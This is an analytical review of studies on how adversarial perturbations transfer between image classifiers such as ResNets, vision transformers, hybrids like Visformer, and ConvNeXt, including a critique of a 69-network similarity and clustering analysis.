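In one part of the benchmark, Wang and colleagues generated each perturbation on four convolutional networks together (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3). The base attack averages the class probabilities from the four networks and takes ten momentum steps to raise the loss of the average. The resulting images fooled ViT 32.2% of the time, PiT 52.6%, Swin 65.3% and Visformer 67.5%.

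Differences in clean error cannot explain this spread. Visformer misclassifies only 14.4% of images under plain I-FGSM perturbations from ResNet-50, so its clean error is probably no higher. Even with a clean error of 14.4%, the base attack would have flipped 62% of Visformer's correct predictions, compared with at most 32% of ViT's.

Attacks from a single source model give similar results. Like GRA, MEF is a gradient-based attack. It looks for flat regions of the source model's loss. TGR and ATT, which are designed for transformer sources, rescale or trim the gradients inside the network. Entries are percentages of images misclassified.

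| Source and attack | VGG-16 | ViT | PiT | Swin | Visformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, I-FGSM | 36.5 | 7.5 | 11.7 | 15.7 | 14.4 |
| ResNet-50, MI-FGSM | 57.9 | 14.5 | 22.5 | 28.1 | 26.2 |
| ResNet-50, GRA | 84.6 | 46.3 | 61.9 | 70.9 | 72.9 |
| ResNet-50, MEF | 95.3 | 68.4 | 80.8 | 88.3 | 88.7 |
| Four convolutional networks, base attack | source | 32.2 | 52.6 | 65.3 | 67.5 |
| ViT, TGR | 80.3 | source | 61.3 | 75.1 | 69.2 |
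| ViT, ATT | 79.7 | source | 68.3 | 81.6 | 75.0 |

Wang and colleagues ran 27 gradient-based attacks from ResNet-50. In every attack, ViT was the hardest of the four targets to fool and PiT the next hardest. The error rates of Swin and Visformer were never more than five points apart. Visformer's was higher in 19 attacks and Swin's in seven, with one tie.

Swin contains no convolutional blocks, so a network can be this vulnerable to perturbations from convolutional networks without using convolution. Swin and Visformer both start from a fine grid and shrink it in stages, and Swin's windowed attention keeps its early layers local, as convolution would. PiT also shrinks its grid but starts from larger patches, and its vulnerability falls between theirs and ViT's. Locality or grid size explains this order at least as well as the use of convolution does. Four networks are too few to choose between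 these explanations, and they may also differ in training data.

### Targeted attacks separate Visformer from Swin

The near-tie between Swin and Visformer disappears in targeted attacks, where the attacker picks a class in advance and succeeds only if the network returns that class. This is much harder than causing any error. Clean errors also have little effect on targeted success rates, since a network that misclassifies a clean image will rarely return the attacker's chosen class by accident.

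Wang and colleagues ran several kinds of targeted attack, with 300 steps instead of ten. One group of nine attacks, crafted on ResNet-50, transforms the image before computing gradients. For example, DeCoWA warps the image, BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of it, and ODI renders it onto random 3D objects. The Everywhere attack works on many small regions at once.

| Targeted attack from ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT | PiT | Swin | Visformer |
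|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODI | 21.3 | 5.4 | 16.7 | 16.9 | 40.2 |
| DeCoWA | 20.7 | 7.2 | 26.7 | 31.5 | 58.3 |
| BSR | 27.2 | 4.4 | 31.1 | 29.2 | 55.8 |
| Everywhere | 64.2 | 23.0 | 46.0 | 54.7 | 72.6 |

Visformer had a higher rate than Swin in all nine attacks, and a higher rate than the fully convolutional VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 in seven of them. A perturbation that pushes ResNet-50 towards a class tends to push Visformer towards the same class, which suggests that the two networks represent classes in similar ways.

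This is plausible because Visformer shares ResNet-50's 7×7 stem, BatchNorm and 3×3 convolutions in its first stage. Training is a less likely cause, because the standard versions of Swin and Visformer were both trained for about 300 epochs with heavy augmentation. But Swin and Visformer differ in stem, normalization and operator, and any of these could explain the gap of 18 to 27 points in the table.

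With ViT as the source, Swin had a higher error rate than Visformer under nine of the ten transformer-source attacks that Wang and colleagues list, usually by four to nine points. Visformer is thus closer to ResNet-50 and further from ViT than Swin is, as the operator hypothesis predicts for a hybrid.

### Do hybrids fall between the two families?

Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of hybrids in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*. Their attack, NAMEA, is based on the observation that convolutional networks and transformers rely on different parts of an image. It locates the areas that matter most to each source network, computes one gradient from those areas and another from the rest of the image, and adds the two. The main experiments use four small source networks (ViT-T, DeiT-T, ResNet-18 and Inception-v3), a perturbation budget of 8/255,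 and one image from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

Zou and colleagues group their targets as nine transformers, eight convolutional networks and six hybrids. They count three sizes each of Twins and CoaT as hybrids, and Visformer, LeViT and ConViT as transformers. With momentum steps, NAMEA fooled the hybrids least often, 48.3% of the time on average, compared with 58.7% for the transformers and 63.2% for the convolutional networks. A plain average of the four sources also fooled the hybrids least often, 34.3% of the time, compared with 39.3% for the transformers and 46.3% for the convolutional networks.

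This result is a weak test of the idea, because any transformer or convolutional target has two sources from its own family. A network that shares only a little with each family could well have the lowest fooling rate. The averages also hide large differences within each group. NAMEA fooled Swin-B only 32.8% of the time and ResNet-152 39.7%, less than any of the six hybrids.

Zou and colleagues ran a better test in an ablation that repeated the attack with sources from one family at a time. One set contained only convolutional networks, including Inception-v3 and BiT-101 (a large ResNet), and the other only transformers, including DeiT-T and Swin-T. The table gives NAMEA's rates with plain iterative steps. The last column divides the rate from transformer sources by the rate from convolutional ones, which partly corrects for how hard each target is to fool in general.

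| Target | Convolutional sources | Transformer sources | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-201 | 44.7 | 25.7 | 0.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 21.1 | 15.3 | 0.7 |
| VGG-16 | 50.9 | 39.5 | 0.8 |
| Visformer-S | 20.6 | 27.5 | 1.3 |
| LeViT | 19.0 | 28.0 | 1.5 |
| PiT-B | 11.8 | 19.4 | 1.6 |
| TNT-S | 22.2 | 51.1 | 2.3 |
| ConViT-B | 12.7 | 54.3 | 4.3 |
| ViT-B | 6.5 | 34.4 | 5.3 |
| Swin-B | 9.2 | 49.7 | 5.4 |
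| DeiT-B | 8.6 | 54.7 | 6.4 |

(The average over the nine targets in the transformer group, 13.4%, implies the figure of 20.6% for Visformer.)

Visformer and LeViT lie between convolutional networks and transformers on this measure. Convolutional sources fool them about three times as often as they fool ViT-B, and transformer sources fool them about half as often as they fool DeiT-B. Zou and colleagues do not say whether their rates include clean errors. If the rates do, removing those errors would move every ratio further from 1.

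The exceptions help show what might affect transfer. ConViT behaves like a transformer, although its name suggests a hybrid. Its attention weights imitate convolution at the start of training, but training can change them, and the model has no convolutional blocks. LeViT behaves like Visformer, even though it mixes information between positions almost entirely through attention after the stem. Both have a stem of overlapping convolutions, BatchNorm and a token grid that shrinks with depth. PiT, whose grid also shrinks, has transfer results close to theirs.

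Swin has the second-highest ratio, which is hard to reconcile with any explanation based on the shrinking grid. Its ratio is probably inflated because the transformer sources include its smaller version, Swin-T. DeiT-B has the same advantage through DeiT-T. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which uses no relative of Swin as a source, Swin's results were much closer to Visformer's.

The ablation does not cover Twins or CoaT, so where they fall between the families is unknown. Their low transfer rates under mixed sources are equally consistent with an intermediate position and with general robustness.

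### Hybrids as sources

The best source model for an attacker may depend on the target. In *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023) compared 48 networks, each as both source and target. The networks include ConViT, LeViT, Twins and a light version of CoaT, but no ConvNeXt.

They argue that a success rate at a fixed budget can mislead. A source that is itself hard to fool needs large perturbations, and large perturbations fool weaker networks whatever direction they take. Their method therefore separates the direction of a perturbation from its size:

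1. Run an attack on the source and keep only the direction of the resulting perturbation.
2. Move the image along that direction until the target makes an error, and record the distortion $d$, the root-mean-square change per pixel value.
3. Record the distortion that a white-box attack needs, using the target's own gradients, and the distortion that a black-box attack needs when it can only submit images to the target and read off the class, up to 2,000 times.
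4. Compute how much of the gap between the black-box and white-box attacks the transferred direction closes:

$$T_{s,t} = \frac{\sum_j \big(d^{\text{black}}_t(j) - d_{s,t}(j)\big)}{\sum_j \big(d^{\text{black}}_t(j) - d^{\text{white}}_t(j)\big)}$$

The sums run over the test images. A score of 1 means the transferred direction works as well as an attack with full access to the target, and 0 means it works no better than blind querying. The score can be negative.

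With a small CoaT-Lite as the target, the white-box attack fooled the network on half the images at a distortion of 0.19 brightness levels, while the black-box attack needed 9.7. A transfer attack from a randomly chosen source did worse than the black-box attack almost half the time. Over all targets, a random source scored −0.16 with the strongest transfer attack tested, which randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient step. For each target, Maho and colleagues excluded sources from the same family. Even the best remaining source for each image brought the score to only about 0.5.

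No single family of source models was best against every target. A small PiT trained by distillation (learning from another network's outputs) was a good source against every target, while the convolutional network DPN-68b was always a bad one. Directions from ConViT worked exceptionally well against Twins, although Maho and colleagues consider the two architectures very different. The best source also changed from image to image, and even the one that was most often best was not the best on about 40% of images.

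Similar architectures generally transferred well to each other. MobileNet-v2 and ReXNet, two families of light convolutional networks, scored close to 0.7. But similarity was a poor guide once Maho and colleagues excluded the target's own family. Picking the source whose predictions on 200 ordinary images most resembled the target's gave a score of 0.18. Ignoring the target and picking, for each image, the source whose direction most easily fooled the other available networks gave 0.38. Combining both criteria gave 0.40. A direction that fools many networks therefore seems more useful than a source that resembles the target.

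The study used only 100 images, and step 2 assumes that the attacker can test the target while adjusting the size of the perturbation. The scores also cannot be converted into transfer rates for perturbations from CoaT or LeViT at the usual limits of 8/255 or 16/255. When Zou and colleagues added a ConViT and a DenseNet to a set of six source models, the average transfer rate of NAMEA with momentum and random resizing rose from 90.4% to 95.2%. This does not isolate ConViT's contribution, because the DenseNet was added at the same time, and the same ConViT-B was also one of the targets. These comparisons therefore do not measure transfer from a single hybrid at a fixed pixel budget.

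### ConvNeXt as a target

ConvNeXt is included in TA-Bench, the benchmark in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023). The benchmark uses a fixed pixel budget of 8/255, with 100 steps of 1/255. Its 5,000 ImageNet validation images are all classified correctly by its ten main networks, so clean errors do not affect the success rates. Each target resizes and crops the image as it would in normal use, which weakens attacks slightly. Li and colleagues report the target's accuracy under attack, and the success rates below are 100 minus that accuracy.

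The table compares perturbations from ResNet-50 and ViT-B. For both, Li and colleagues used an attack that draws more of its gradient from the network's skip connections. They combined it with momentum and random changes to the image, including noise, resizing, shifting and removing patches from the perturbation.

| Target | From ResNet-50 | From ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 97.3 | 71.7 |
| Inception-v3 | 92.1 | 63.6 |
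| ConvNeXt-B | 71.5 | 66.3 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 70.6 | 62.8 |
| BEiT-B | 63.2 | 84.4 |
| Mixer-B | 61.3 | 74.1 |
| DeiT-B | 52.4 | 71.2 |
| Swin-B | 52.3 | 76.7 |

Perturbations from ResNet-50 fool ConvNeXt-B less often than the older convolutional networks and more often than the transformers. Its fooling rate is about 20 points below Inception-v3's and 19 points above Swin-B's.

The comparison with Swin-B is the most informative because the two networks share 4×4 patches, a grid that shrinks with depth, LayerNorm and a similar training recipe. They differ mainly in the operator, since ConvNeXt uses convolution and Swin-B uses windowed attention. ResNet-50's perturbations transfer better to ConvNeXt, by 19 points, and ViT-B's transfer better to Swin-B, by 10 points. Both differences fit the operator hypothesis. If one network were simply more robust, both sets of perturbations would have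 transferred better to the other.

Training data may still be a confounder. Public versions of ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B exist with and without pre-training on ImageNet-21K, and Li and colleagues took their models from a public library. Training can matter a great deal here. DeiT-B and BEiT-B have the same architecture but different training, and BEiT-B's error rate was 11 points higher than DeiT-B's under ResNet-50's perturbations and 13 points higher under ViT-B's. However, both differences go in the same direction, unlike those between ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B.

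The stem does not seem to explain the gap between ConvNeXt and the older convolutional networks. EfficientNetV2-M, a convolutional network from 2021, has an ordinary stem of overlapping filters and uses BatchNorm, yet its rates are within four points of ConvNeXt-B's from both sources. Both networks are more accurate than VGG-19 and Inception-v3 and were trained with more recent recipes.

ConvNeXt's position depends on the attack, though. Li and colleagues also tested attacks that train a separate network to produce perturbations, with ResNet-152 as the source:

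| Attack from ResNet-152 | EfficientNetV2-M | ConvNeXt-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative, with momentum and random changes | 67.6 | 70.8 | 49.8 |
| GAPF (trained generator) | 52.9 | 40.2 | 19.7 |
| BIA (trained generator) | 24.8 | 12.9 | 8.2 |

ConvNeXt-B is as vulnerable as EfficientNetV2-M to the iterative attack, but its vulnerability to BIA is closer to Swin-B's. Perturbations from trained generators, such as BIA's, may depend more on features specific to older convolutional networks, and ConvNeXt may respond less strongly to those features. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

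### ConvNeXt as a source

ConvNeXt is also one of the better sources in TA-Bench. The next table gives the average rate against the other nine networks. The NAA attack disrupts the intermediate features that contribute most to the network's decision.

| Source | I-FGSM | NAA with I-FGSM steps | Momentum and random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 12.2 | 29.7 | 64.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 11.7 | 36.1 | 66.4 |
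| ViT-B | 9.7 | 35.0 | 67.3 |
| Swin-B | 5.2 | 20.7 | 54.8 |
| Mixer-B | 5.6 | 25.7 | 53.4 |

Rates with plain I-FGSM are very low for every source, partly because the perturbation budget is half the one Wang and colleagues used. In tests by Zou and colleagues, raising the budget alone from 8/255 to 16/255 increased NAMEA's average rate from about 61% to 86%.

ConvNeXt-B is at or near the top in each column, and Swin-B is 6 to 15 points behind it, although they share a stem and layout. ViT-B and Mixer-B also share a stem but differ by 14 points in the last column. Patchification therefore does not determine how well attacks from a source model transfer. Differences of two or three points between ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B mean little, because each average excludes its own source and therefore covers slightly different targets.

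ConvNeXt-B's highest rate came from linear backpropagation, which ignores the activation functions when computing the gradient. Combined with momentum and random changes to the image, it raised ConvNeXt-B's average rate to 81.2%, just below the best result in the comparison, 81.4% from DeiT-B with another method. Linear backpropagation on ConvNeXt-B gave the best result against a further 15 targets.

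The same method did not help ConvNeXt-B with plain I-FGSM steps, where the average rate was 11.0%, compared with 11.7% for I-FGSM alone. On EfficientNetV2-M with the stronger steps, it lowered the average from 47.0% to 9.9%. ConvNeXt has only one activation function per block, which may make it easier to ignore activation functions without distorting the gradient.

Averages over nine targets do not show whether ConvNeXt-B's perturbations mainly fool other convolutional networks or transformers, a difference that would help separate the competing hypotheses. If the operator matters most, ConvNeXt should fool ResNet-50 more readily than it fools Swin, whereas the order should reverse if the stem and training recipe matter most. All the ConvNeXt rates above come from ConvNeXt-B at a single pixel budget, so they do not show whether smaller versions or versions trained on other data would behave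 the same way.

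## A statistical comparison of 69 classifiers

Public networks as well matched as Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B are rare, and results from a single pair can be misleading. Hwang and colleagues (first version 2022, final version 2024) tried to avoid these problems by measuring transfer between 69 ImageNet classifiers, which form 2,346 pairs. They fitted a statistical model that predicts how similar two networks are from the design features in which they differ. They concluded that large design choices, such as the general type of network and its stem, affect similarity more than small ones, such as the kind of convolution.

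### From transfer rates to a similarity score

Hwang and colleagues took the networks from PyTorch Image Models, a public library of trained classifiers. They kept networks with accuracy between 79% and 83%, and left out those that had used extra training data or distillation and those with unusually small or large input images. The accuracy limit excludes the original MLP-Mixer, since Mixer-B/16 reaches only 76.5%. Three other MLP models qualified: ResMLP-S24, ResMLP-B24 and gMLP-S, which uses a fully connected layer across tokens as a gate. ConvNeXt-T is the only ConvNeXt among the 69 networks.

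Hwang and colleagues attacked each network with 50 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255, using 5,000 images, a tenth of the validation set. Their score for a pair of networks $A$ and $B$ is Similarity by Attack Transferability, or SAT:

$$\mathrm{SAT}(A,B) = \log\left[\max\left\{\varepsilon_s,\ \frac{100}{2|X_{AB}|}\sum_{x \in X_{AB}}\Big(\mathbb{1}\big(A(x_B)\neq y\big) + \mathbb{1}\big(B(x_A)\neq y\big)\Big)\right\}\right]$$

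$X_{AB}$ is the set of images that both networks classify correctly, $x_A$ is the image with a perturbation computed on $A$, and $x_B$ is the image with one computed on $B$. The fraction is the transfer rate in percent, averaged over the two directions. The small constant $\varepsilon_s$ keeps the logarithm finite when nothing transfers.

The transfer rate, in percent, is $e$ raised to the power of the score. A network paired with itself scores about 4.6, which is log 100, because the attack nearly always succeeds. The average score over the 69 networks is 2.73, or a transfer rate of about 15%. Since this is an average of logarithms, the arithmetic mean of the rates must be somewhat higher. An increase of 0.69 in the score doubles the rate, so a step from 2% to 4% counts as much in the analysis as a step from 40% to 80%.

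The score doesn't show whether attacks transfer better in one direction than the other. In the corrected figures from Benz and colleagues, ViT-B's perturbations flip 26.6% of ResNet-50's correct answers, and ResNet-50's flip 9.3% of ViT-B's. The mean is 18%, so the pair would score 2.89, the same as if both rates were 18%.

Hwang and colleagues justify the score by linking it to decision boundaries, the surfaces in pixel space where a network's answer changes. They assume an ideal attack, which moves an image just across $A$'s boundary and stops. If $B$'s boundary is close to $A$'s, the image will usually have crossed both, and if $B$'s boundary is much further out, $B$ will still answer correctly. PGD does not stop just past the boundary, and it also follows features specific to its source network, so a low score can reflect a weak attack as well as a difference between the networks.

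The score is at least stable across samples of images. Hwang and colleagues repeated the measurement for ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T on ten samples and found a standard deviation of 0.77 percentage points with 5,000 images, compared with 1.88 points with 500.

They also checked whether the choice of attack matters. For eight of the networks, scores from PGD and AutoAttack had a correlation of 0.98. They report similar agreement for momentum attacks, for a version of PGD restricted to low frequencies (coarse, smooth patterns), and for the generator-based attack BIA, using only existing generators. They ran PatchFool, an attack designed for vision transformers, on ViT-S alone and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the other 68 networks, where the correlation with PGD was 0.91.

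The ordering of pairs therefore seems to depend little on the attack, but the eight networks include neither a ConvNeXt nor an MLP model, the types that matter most here. In the tests by Li and colleagues, ConvNeXt-B's position relative to other networks changed with the attack. The rates can also differ between attacks despite a high correlation, since stronger attacks raise them for nearly every pair.

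### Which features predict the score

Hwang and colleagues described each network by 13 features and then estimated how much each feature contributes to similarity:

1. For every pair, note which features differ between the two networks.
2. Fit a gradient boosting regressor to predict SAT from these differences. This is a sequence of 500 decision trees, each of which corrects part of the error that the earlier ones left.
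3. Shuffle one feature across the pairs, so that it no longer carries information, and measure how much worse the predictions become. Repeat this ten times and take the average.

The last step gives the permutation importance of a feature $j$,

$$I_j = s - \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} s_{k,j}$$

where $s$ measures how well the regressor fits the original data and $s_{k,j}$ how well it fits after the $k$-th shuffle of feature $j$. The table lists the features from most to least important.

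| Rank | Feature | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Base architecture | convolutional, transformer, MLP, hybrid, or found by automated search |
| 2 | Stem | filter size and stride of the first layers |
| 3 | Input resolution | 224, 240, 256 or 299 pixels |
| 4 | Normalization | BatchNorm, LayerNorm, others, or none |
| 5 | Hierarchical structure | yes or no |
| 6 | Activation function | ReLU, GELU, SiLU and others |
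| 7 | Pooling in the stem | yes or no |
| 8 | Two-dimensional self-attention | yes or no |
| 9 | Attention over channels | yes or no |
| 10 | Depthwise convolution | yes or no |
| 11 | Group convolution | yes or no |
| 12 | Final pooling | average over positions, or a class token |
| 13 | Place of the channel attention | middle or end of each block |

Hwang and colleagues identify base architecture as the strongest feature. They rate the stem and input resolution as about as important as normalization, activation and attention, and they describe depthwise convolution as ineffective.

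These features do not match the three candidate predictors of transfer very well. The stem feature records only whether two networks have the same stem, so a stem of 4×4 patches counts as equally different from one of 16×16 patches and from the overlapping 7×7 convolution of ResNet-50. The stem's high rank therefore suggests that networks with identical stems are similar, but not that all patchified networks are.

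Base architecture is an equally rough proxy for the token-mixing operator. One category is for networks found by automated search, so ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B2 count as different although both mix tokens by convolution. BoTNet and HaloNet, which are ResNets with self-attention in some blocks, count as convolutional, and so does PoolFormer, which mixes tokens by pooling. PiT-S counts as a transformer and the larger PiT-B as a hybrid. The separate self-attention feature does not fix this, because Hwang and colleagues use it only for attention inside convolutional designs and enter "no" for ViT and Swin.

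The depthwise convolution feature covers ConvNeXt and ConvMixer, which use it to mix tokens, and also Twins, which uses it alongside attention. Most of the difference between convolution and attention falls under base architecture instead, so the low rank of depthwise convolution does not mean that the choice between them is unimportant.

### The ten clusters

Hwang and colleagues also used spectral clustering to group the networks by their SAT scores alone. This method treats the networks as points joined by links and looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. It normalizes the Laplacian $L = D - A$, where $A$ is the table of SAT scores and $D$ is the diagonal matrix of its row sums. It then computes ten eigenvectors of the normalized Laplacian and groups the networks by their values in those eigenvectors.

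Hwang and colleagues chose the number of clusters, ten, and the method assigns every network to a cluster even if it fits none of them well. They saw only "a weak block pattern" in the raw scores. The clusters do have some practical meaning. Averaging the outputs of five networks from one cluster lowered the error by 12.6% relative to the average member, compared with 14.1% for five networks from five clusters. Five networks picked at random did almost as well, at 14.0%, presumably because a random pick usually covers several clusters.

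| Cluster | Networks | Stem | Input size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeiT-S, DeiT-B, ViT-S/16, ConViT-B, CrossViT-B, ResMLP-S24, gMLP-S | 16×16 patches | 224 (CrossViT-B 240) |
| 2 | Swin-T, S3 (a Swin found by search), two Twins, NesT-T, CoaT-Lite Small, ConvNeXt-T, ResMLP-B24 | 4×4 patches (ResMLP-B24 8×8) | 224 |
| 3 | Visformer-S, PiT-S, PiT-B, TNT-S, two XCiT, HaloRegNetZ-B | overlapping filters of various sizes | 224 |
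| 4 | HaloNet-50, BoTNet-26, LambdaResNet-50, GC-ResNeXt-50, ECA-HaloNeXt, ECA-BoTNeXt-26 | three 3×3 convolutions, then pooling | 256 |
| 5 | Halo2BoTNet-50, LamHaloBoTNet-50, SE-BoTNet-33, SE-HaloNet-33, GC-ResNet-50, ECA-ResNet-33 | three 3×3 convolutions, no pooling | 256 |
| 6 | ResNet-50 and nine close relatives, DPN-107, Xception-65 | 7×7 convolution, then pooling (Xception-65 3×3) | 224 (Xception-65 299) |
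| 7 | EfficientNet-B2, FBNetV3-G, ReXNet, RegNetY-32, MixNet-XL, NF-RegNet-B1 | one 3×3 convolution | 224 to 256 |
| 8 | ConvMixer-1536/20, PoolFormer-M48, ResNeSt-50, two versions of NFNet-L0, a modified ResNet-V2-50 | mixed (ConvMixer 7×7 patches) | 224 |
| 9 | ViT-B/32, R26+ViT-S, ResNet-101-C, RegNetX-320, DLA-X-102, eSE-VoVNet-39, HRNet | mixed (ViT-B/32 32×32 patches) | 224 |
| 10 | CSPResNet-50, CSPResNeXt-50, CSPDarkNet-53, NF-ResNet-50 | 7×7 convolution, then pooling (CSPDarkNet-53 3×3) | 256 |

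The stems and input sizes come from Hwang and colleagues' feature list for each network. They also give each cluster five keywords, some of which contradict the list. For example, one keyword for Visformer's cluster is pooling in the stem, but according to the list, none of the seven networks in that cluster has it.

Seventeen of the 69 networks cut the image into non-overlapping patches, and fifteen of these make up all of clusters 1 and 2. The two clusters are split by patch size, with all the networks that use 16×16 patches in cluster 1 and all those that use 4×4 patches in cluster 2.

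The MLP models follow the same pattern. ResMLP-S24 and gMLP-S have 16×16 patches and fall in cluster 1 with DeiT and ViT-S, although they have no attention. ResMLP-B24 has the same kind of architecture as ResMLP-S24 but uses 8×8 patches, and it falls in cluster 2 with Swin. If the operator determined the clusters, the two ResMLPs would be in the same one. However, ResMLP-B24 is also much larger, so patch size may not be the only reason they are separated. The result agrees with tests by Zhang and colleagues, in which adversarial examples made on ViT-B/16 fooled MLP models more reliably than those made on Swin-T.

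ConvNeXt-T clusters with Swin-T rather than with any other convolutional network, so convolution does not determine its place either. Apart from the operator, it resembles Swin in most respects, including the training recipe. ConvNeXt-T shares a cluster with the two Twins networks, which use attention, but this does not necessarily mean that perturbations transfer easily between them. The clustering is also compatible with Li and colleagues' finding for the larger versions, where ResNet-50's perturbations fooled ConvNeXt-B much more often than Swin-B, because a network can be most similar to Swin overall and still be closer to ResNet-50 than Swin is.

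ConvMixer shows that two networks that both use patches don't always fall in the same cluster. Like ConvNeXt, it uses patches, GELU and depthwise convolution, though its patches are a different size (7×7). Yet it falls in cluster 8 with NFNet and PoolFormer, neither of which patchifies the image. ConvMixer also differs from ConvNeXt in using BatchNorm, keeping a single resolution and following a different training recipe, and any of these could explain the separation. A transfer experiment on ConvMixer by Iijima and colleagues gives more direct evidence about the effect of its patches. The other exception is ViT-B/32, which falls in cluster 9 with several convolutional networks. The networks in that cluster share no common stem, operator or normalization, and may be grouped together only because they fit nowhere else.

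The attention-based networks with overlapping stems, including Visformer and PiT, form their own cluster. Some of them shrink their grid and others, such as XCiT, do not, so the layout does not explain the grouping. Zou and colleagues' ablation, which used different attacks and sources, supports the grouping. Transformer sources had a smaller advantage over convolutional ones against Visformer-S, PiT-B and TNT-S than against the four targets with non-overlapping patches.

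The stem also doesn't explain Visformer's cluster. Visformer has ResNet-50's 7×7 convolution with stride 2 and its BatchNorm, but it is not grouped with the ResNets. All eleven convolutional networks with that stem and an input size of 224 are in cluster 6, while both hybrids with it are in other clusters. Among attention-based networks the clusters follow the stem, but something else, plausibly self-attention, separates the hybrids from ResNets with the same stem.

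### Input size as a confounder

Hybrids built from ResNets, such as BoTNet and HaloNet, are in clusters 4 and 5, while hybrids closer to transformers, such as Visformer, Twins and CoaT, are in other clusters. All twelve networks in clusters 4 and 5 take images of 256 by 256 pixels, and those other hybrids take 224 by 224, so either ResNet ancestry or input size could explain the separation.

This matters because Hwang and colleagues resize the perturbed image when the source and target take different sizes. Resizing interpolates between pixels, which smooths the fine structure of the perturbation and changes its spacing. A pattern that repeats every 16 pixels at a width of 224 repeats every 18.3 pixels at 256, so it no longer lines up with the target's patches. Two networks with very similar architectures may therefore get a low score if their input sizes differ.

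The clusters follow input size closely. Eighteen networks take 256-pixel images, and sixteen of them are in clusters 4, 5 and 10, which contain no network with another size. Only cluster 7 mixes 224 and 256. A ResNet-50 with group normalization instead of BatchNorm takes 224-pixel images and is clustered with the other ResNets. NF-ResNet-50, which has no normalization layers, takes 256-pixel images and is in cluster 10. Input size could explain this difference just as well as the missing normalization.

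Input resolution may therefore rank third in importance as much because of the test procedure as because of the networks. However, resizing cannot explain all the differences between clusters. Clusters 4 and 5 have the same input size and both contain ResNets with and without self-attention, but all networks in cluster 4 have a pooling layer at the end of the stem and none in cluster 5 do. Clusters 1, 2 and 3 are also distinct despite having nearly the same input size. In these cases the stem, or something that accompanies it, appears to matter independently of input size.

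### How reliable the ranking is

The features are strongly correlated, which makes permutation importance hard to interpret. All ten networks Hwang and colleagues list as transformers use LayerNorm and GELU. Of the 39 they list as convolutional, only ConvNeXt-T uses both. Networks with different base architectures usually also differ in normalization, activation and stem.

Shuffling one of these features produces pairs that hardly exist, such as a ResNet and a DeiT with the same normalization, and the regressor has to guess their scores from very different pairs. According to *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), this leads random forests, which also combine many decision trees, to exaggerate the importance of correlated features. One alternative is to shuffle a feature only among cases that are alike in the other features. But *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated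 Local Effects* (2025) points out that this can substantially understate a correlated feature's importance, because the other features supply the same information. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) adds that changing the shuffling scheme also changes what the importance value means.

No method could therefore reliably rank base architecture, stem, normalization and activation from these data. The regression supports the weaker claim that these features together predict transfer better than details such as the position of channel attention.

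The 2,346 pairs are also weaker evidence than 2,346 independent observations would be, because they come from 69 networks, each of which appears in 68 pairs. If ConvNeXt-T were unusually hard to attack for some reason specific to its weights, all 68 of its pairs would score low, and the regressor could attribute this to any feature that sets ConvNeXt-T apart. Only three of the networks are MLP models, so the 201 pairs that include at least one MLP model all depend on those three.

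Individual networks often differ in this way. In the 48-network comparison by Maho and colleagues, ResNets were fairly easy targets, while small versions of PiT and ConViT were hard ones. The feature differences for a pair of networks cannot capture whether one of them is generally weak or strong.

Hwang and colleagues do not report how well the regressor predicts scores for pairs it was not fitted to. It has 500 trees of up to twelve levels and only 13 inputs, so it can distinguish almost any combination of differences and may partly memorize the scores. A good test would set aside all pairs that include any of a few chosen networks, fit the regressor to the rest, and predict the missing scores. Setting aside random pairs would not be enough, because the same networks would still appear in the fitting data.

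### What the averaged score hides

Averaging the two directions of transfer between a pair of models loses the most information when their architectures differ most. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) compared ResNet, DenseNet and VGG models and found that transfer was asymmetric, more obviously so between different architectures. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical-image classifiers, found that transfer between vision transformers was uniformly high, at 91.1% to 93.4%, while transfer between convolutional networks was asymmetric and ranged from 72% to 82.4%.

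Hwang and colleagues give a figure that indicates how large the loss is in their own data. They propose a shortcut for placing a new network among the 69, in which one attacks only the new network and tries the results on the others. The one-sided score had a correlation of 0.82 with the full score. That sounds high, but the full score already contains the one-sided rate as half of its average. If the rates in the two directions vary equally and have a correlation $r$, then each correlates with their average at

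$$\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}$$

and a value of 0.82 gives $r \approx 0.34$. This is a rough estimate that ignores the logarithm. It nevertheless suggests that knowing how often $A$'s perturbations fool $B$ gives only modest information about the reverse.

An attacker has one source and one target, so the one-sided rate is the relevant one. Maho and colleagues likewise concluded that their own symmetric measure of model similarity was not sufficient for choosing a source. The ranking by Hwang and colleagues concerns mutual similarity, so a feature that made a network a good source but a hard target could have little effect on it.

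### The missing training recipe

None of the 13 features describes training. If networks with the same stem also tend to have the same training recipe, the regressor will attribute the recipe's effect to the stem. Several networks in clusters 4 and 5 are custom designs from the library, so they plausibly share a recipe. Hwang and colleagues compared copies of ResNet-50 and ViT-S trained in different ways and concluded that training matters less than architecture, but this does not control for the recipe in the comparison of the 69 networks.

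Hwang and colleagues may also have failed to exclude all extra training data. Hugging Face's page *vit_small_patch16_224.augreg_in21k_ft_in1k*, for a ViT-S/16 from the same library, lists ImageNet-21K as well as the standard ImageNet among the model's training sets. The library version they used may have supplied other weights. If it supplied these, a ViT-S with extra pre-training still landed beside DeiT-S, which would be mild evidence that data matters less than architecture for the clusters.

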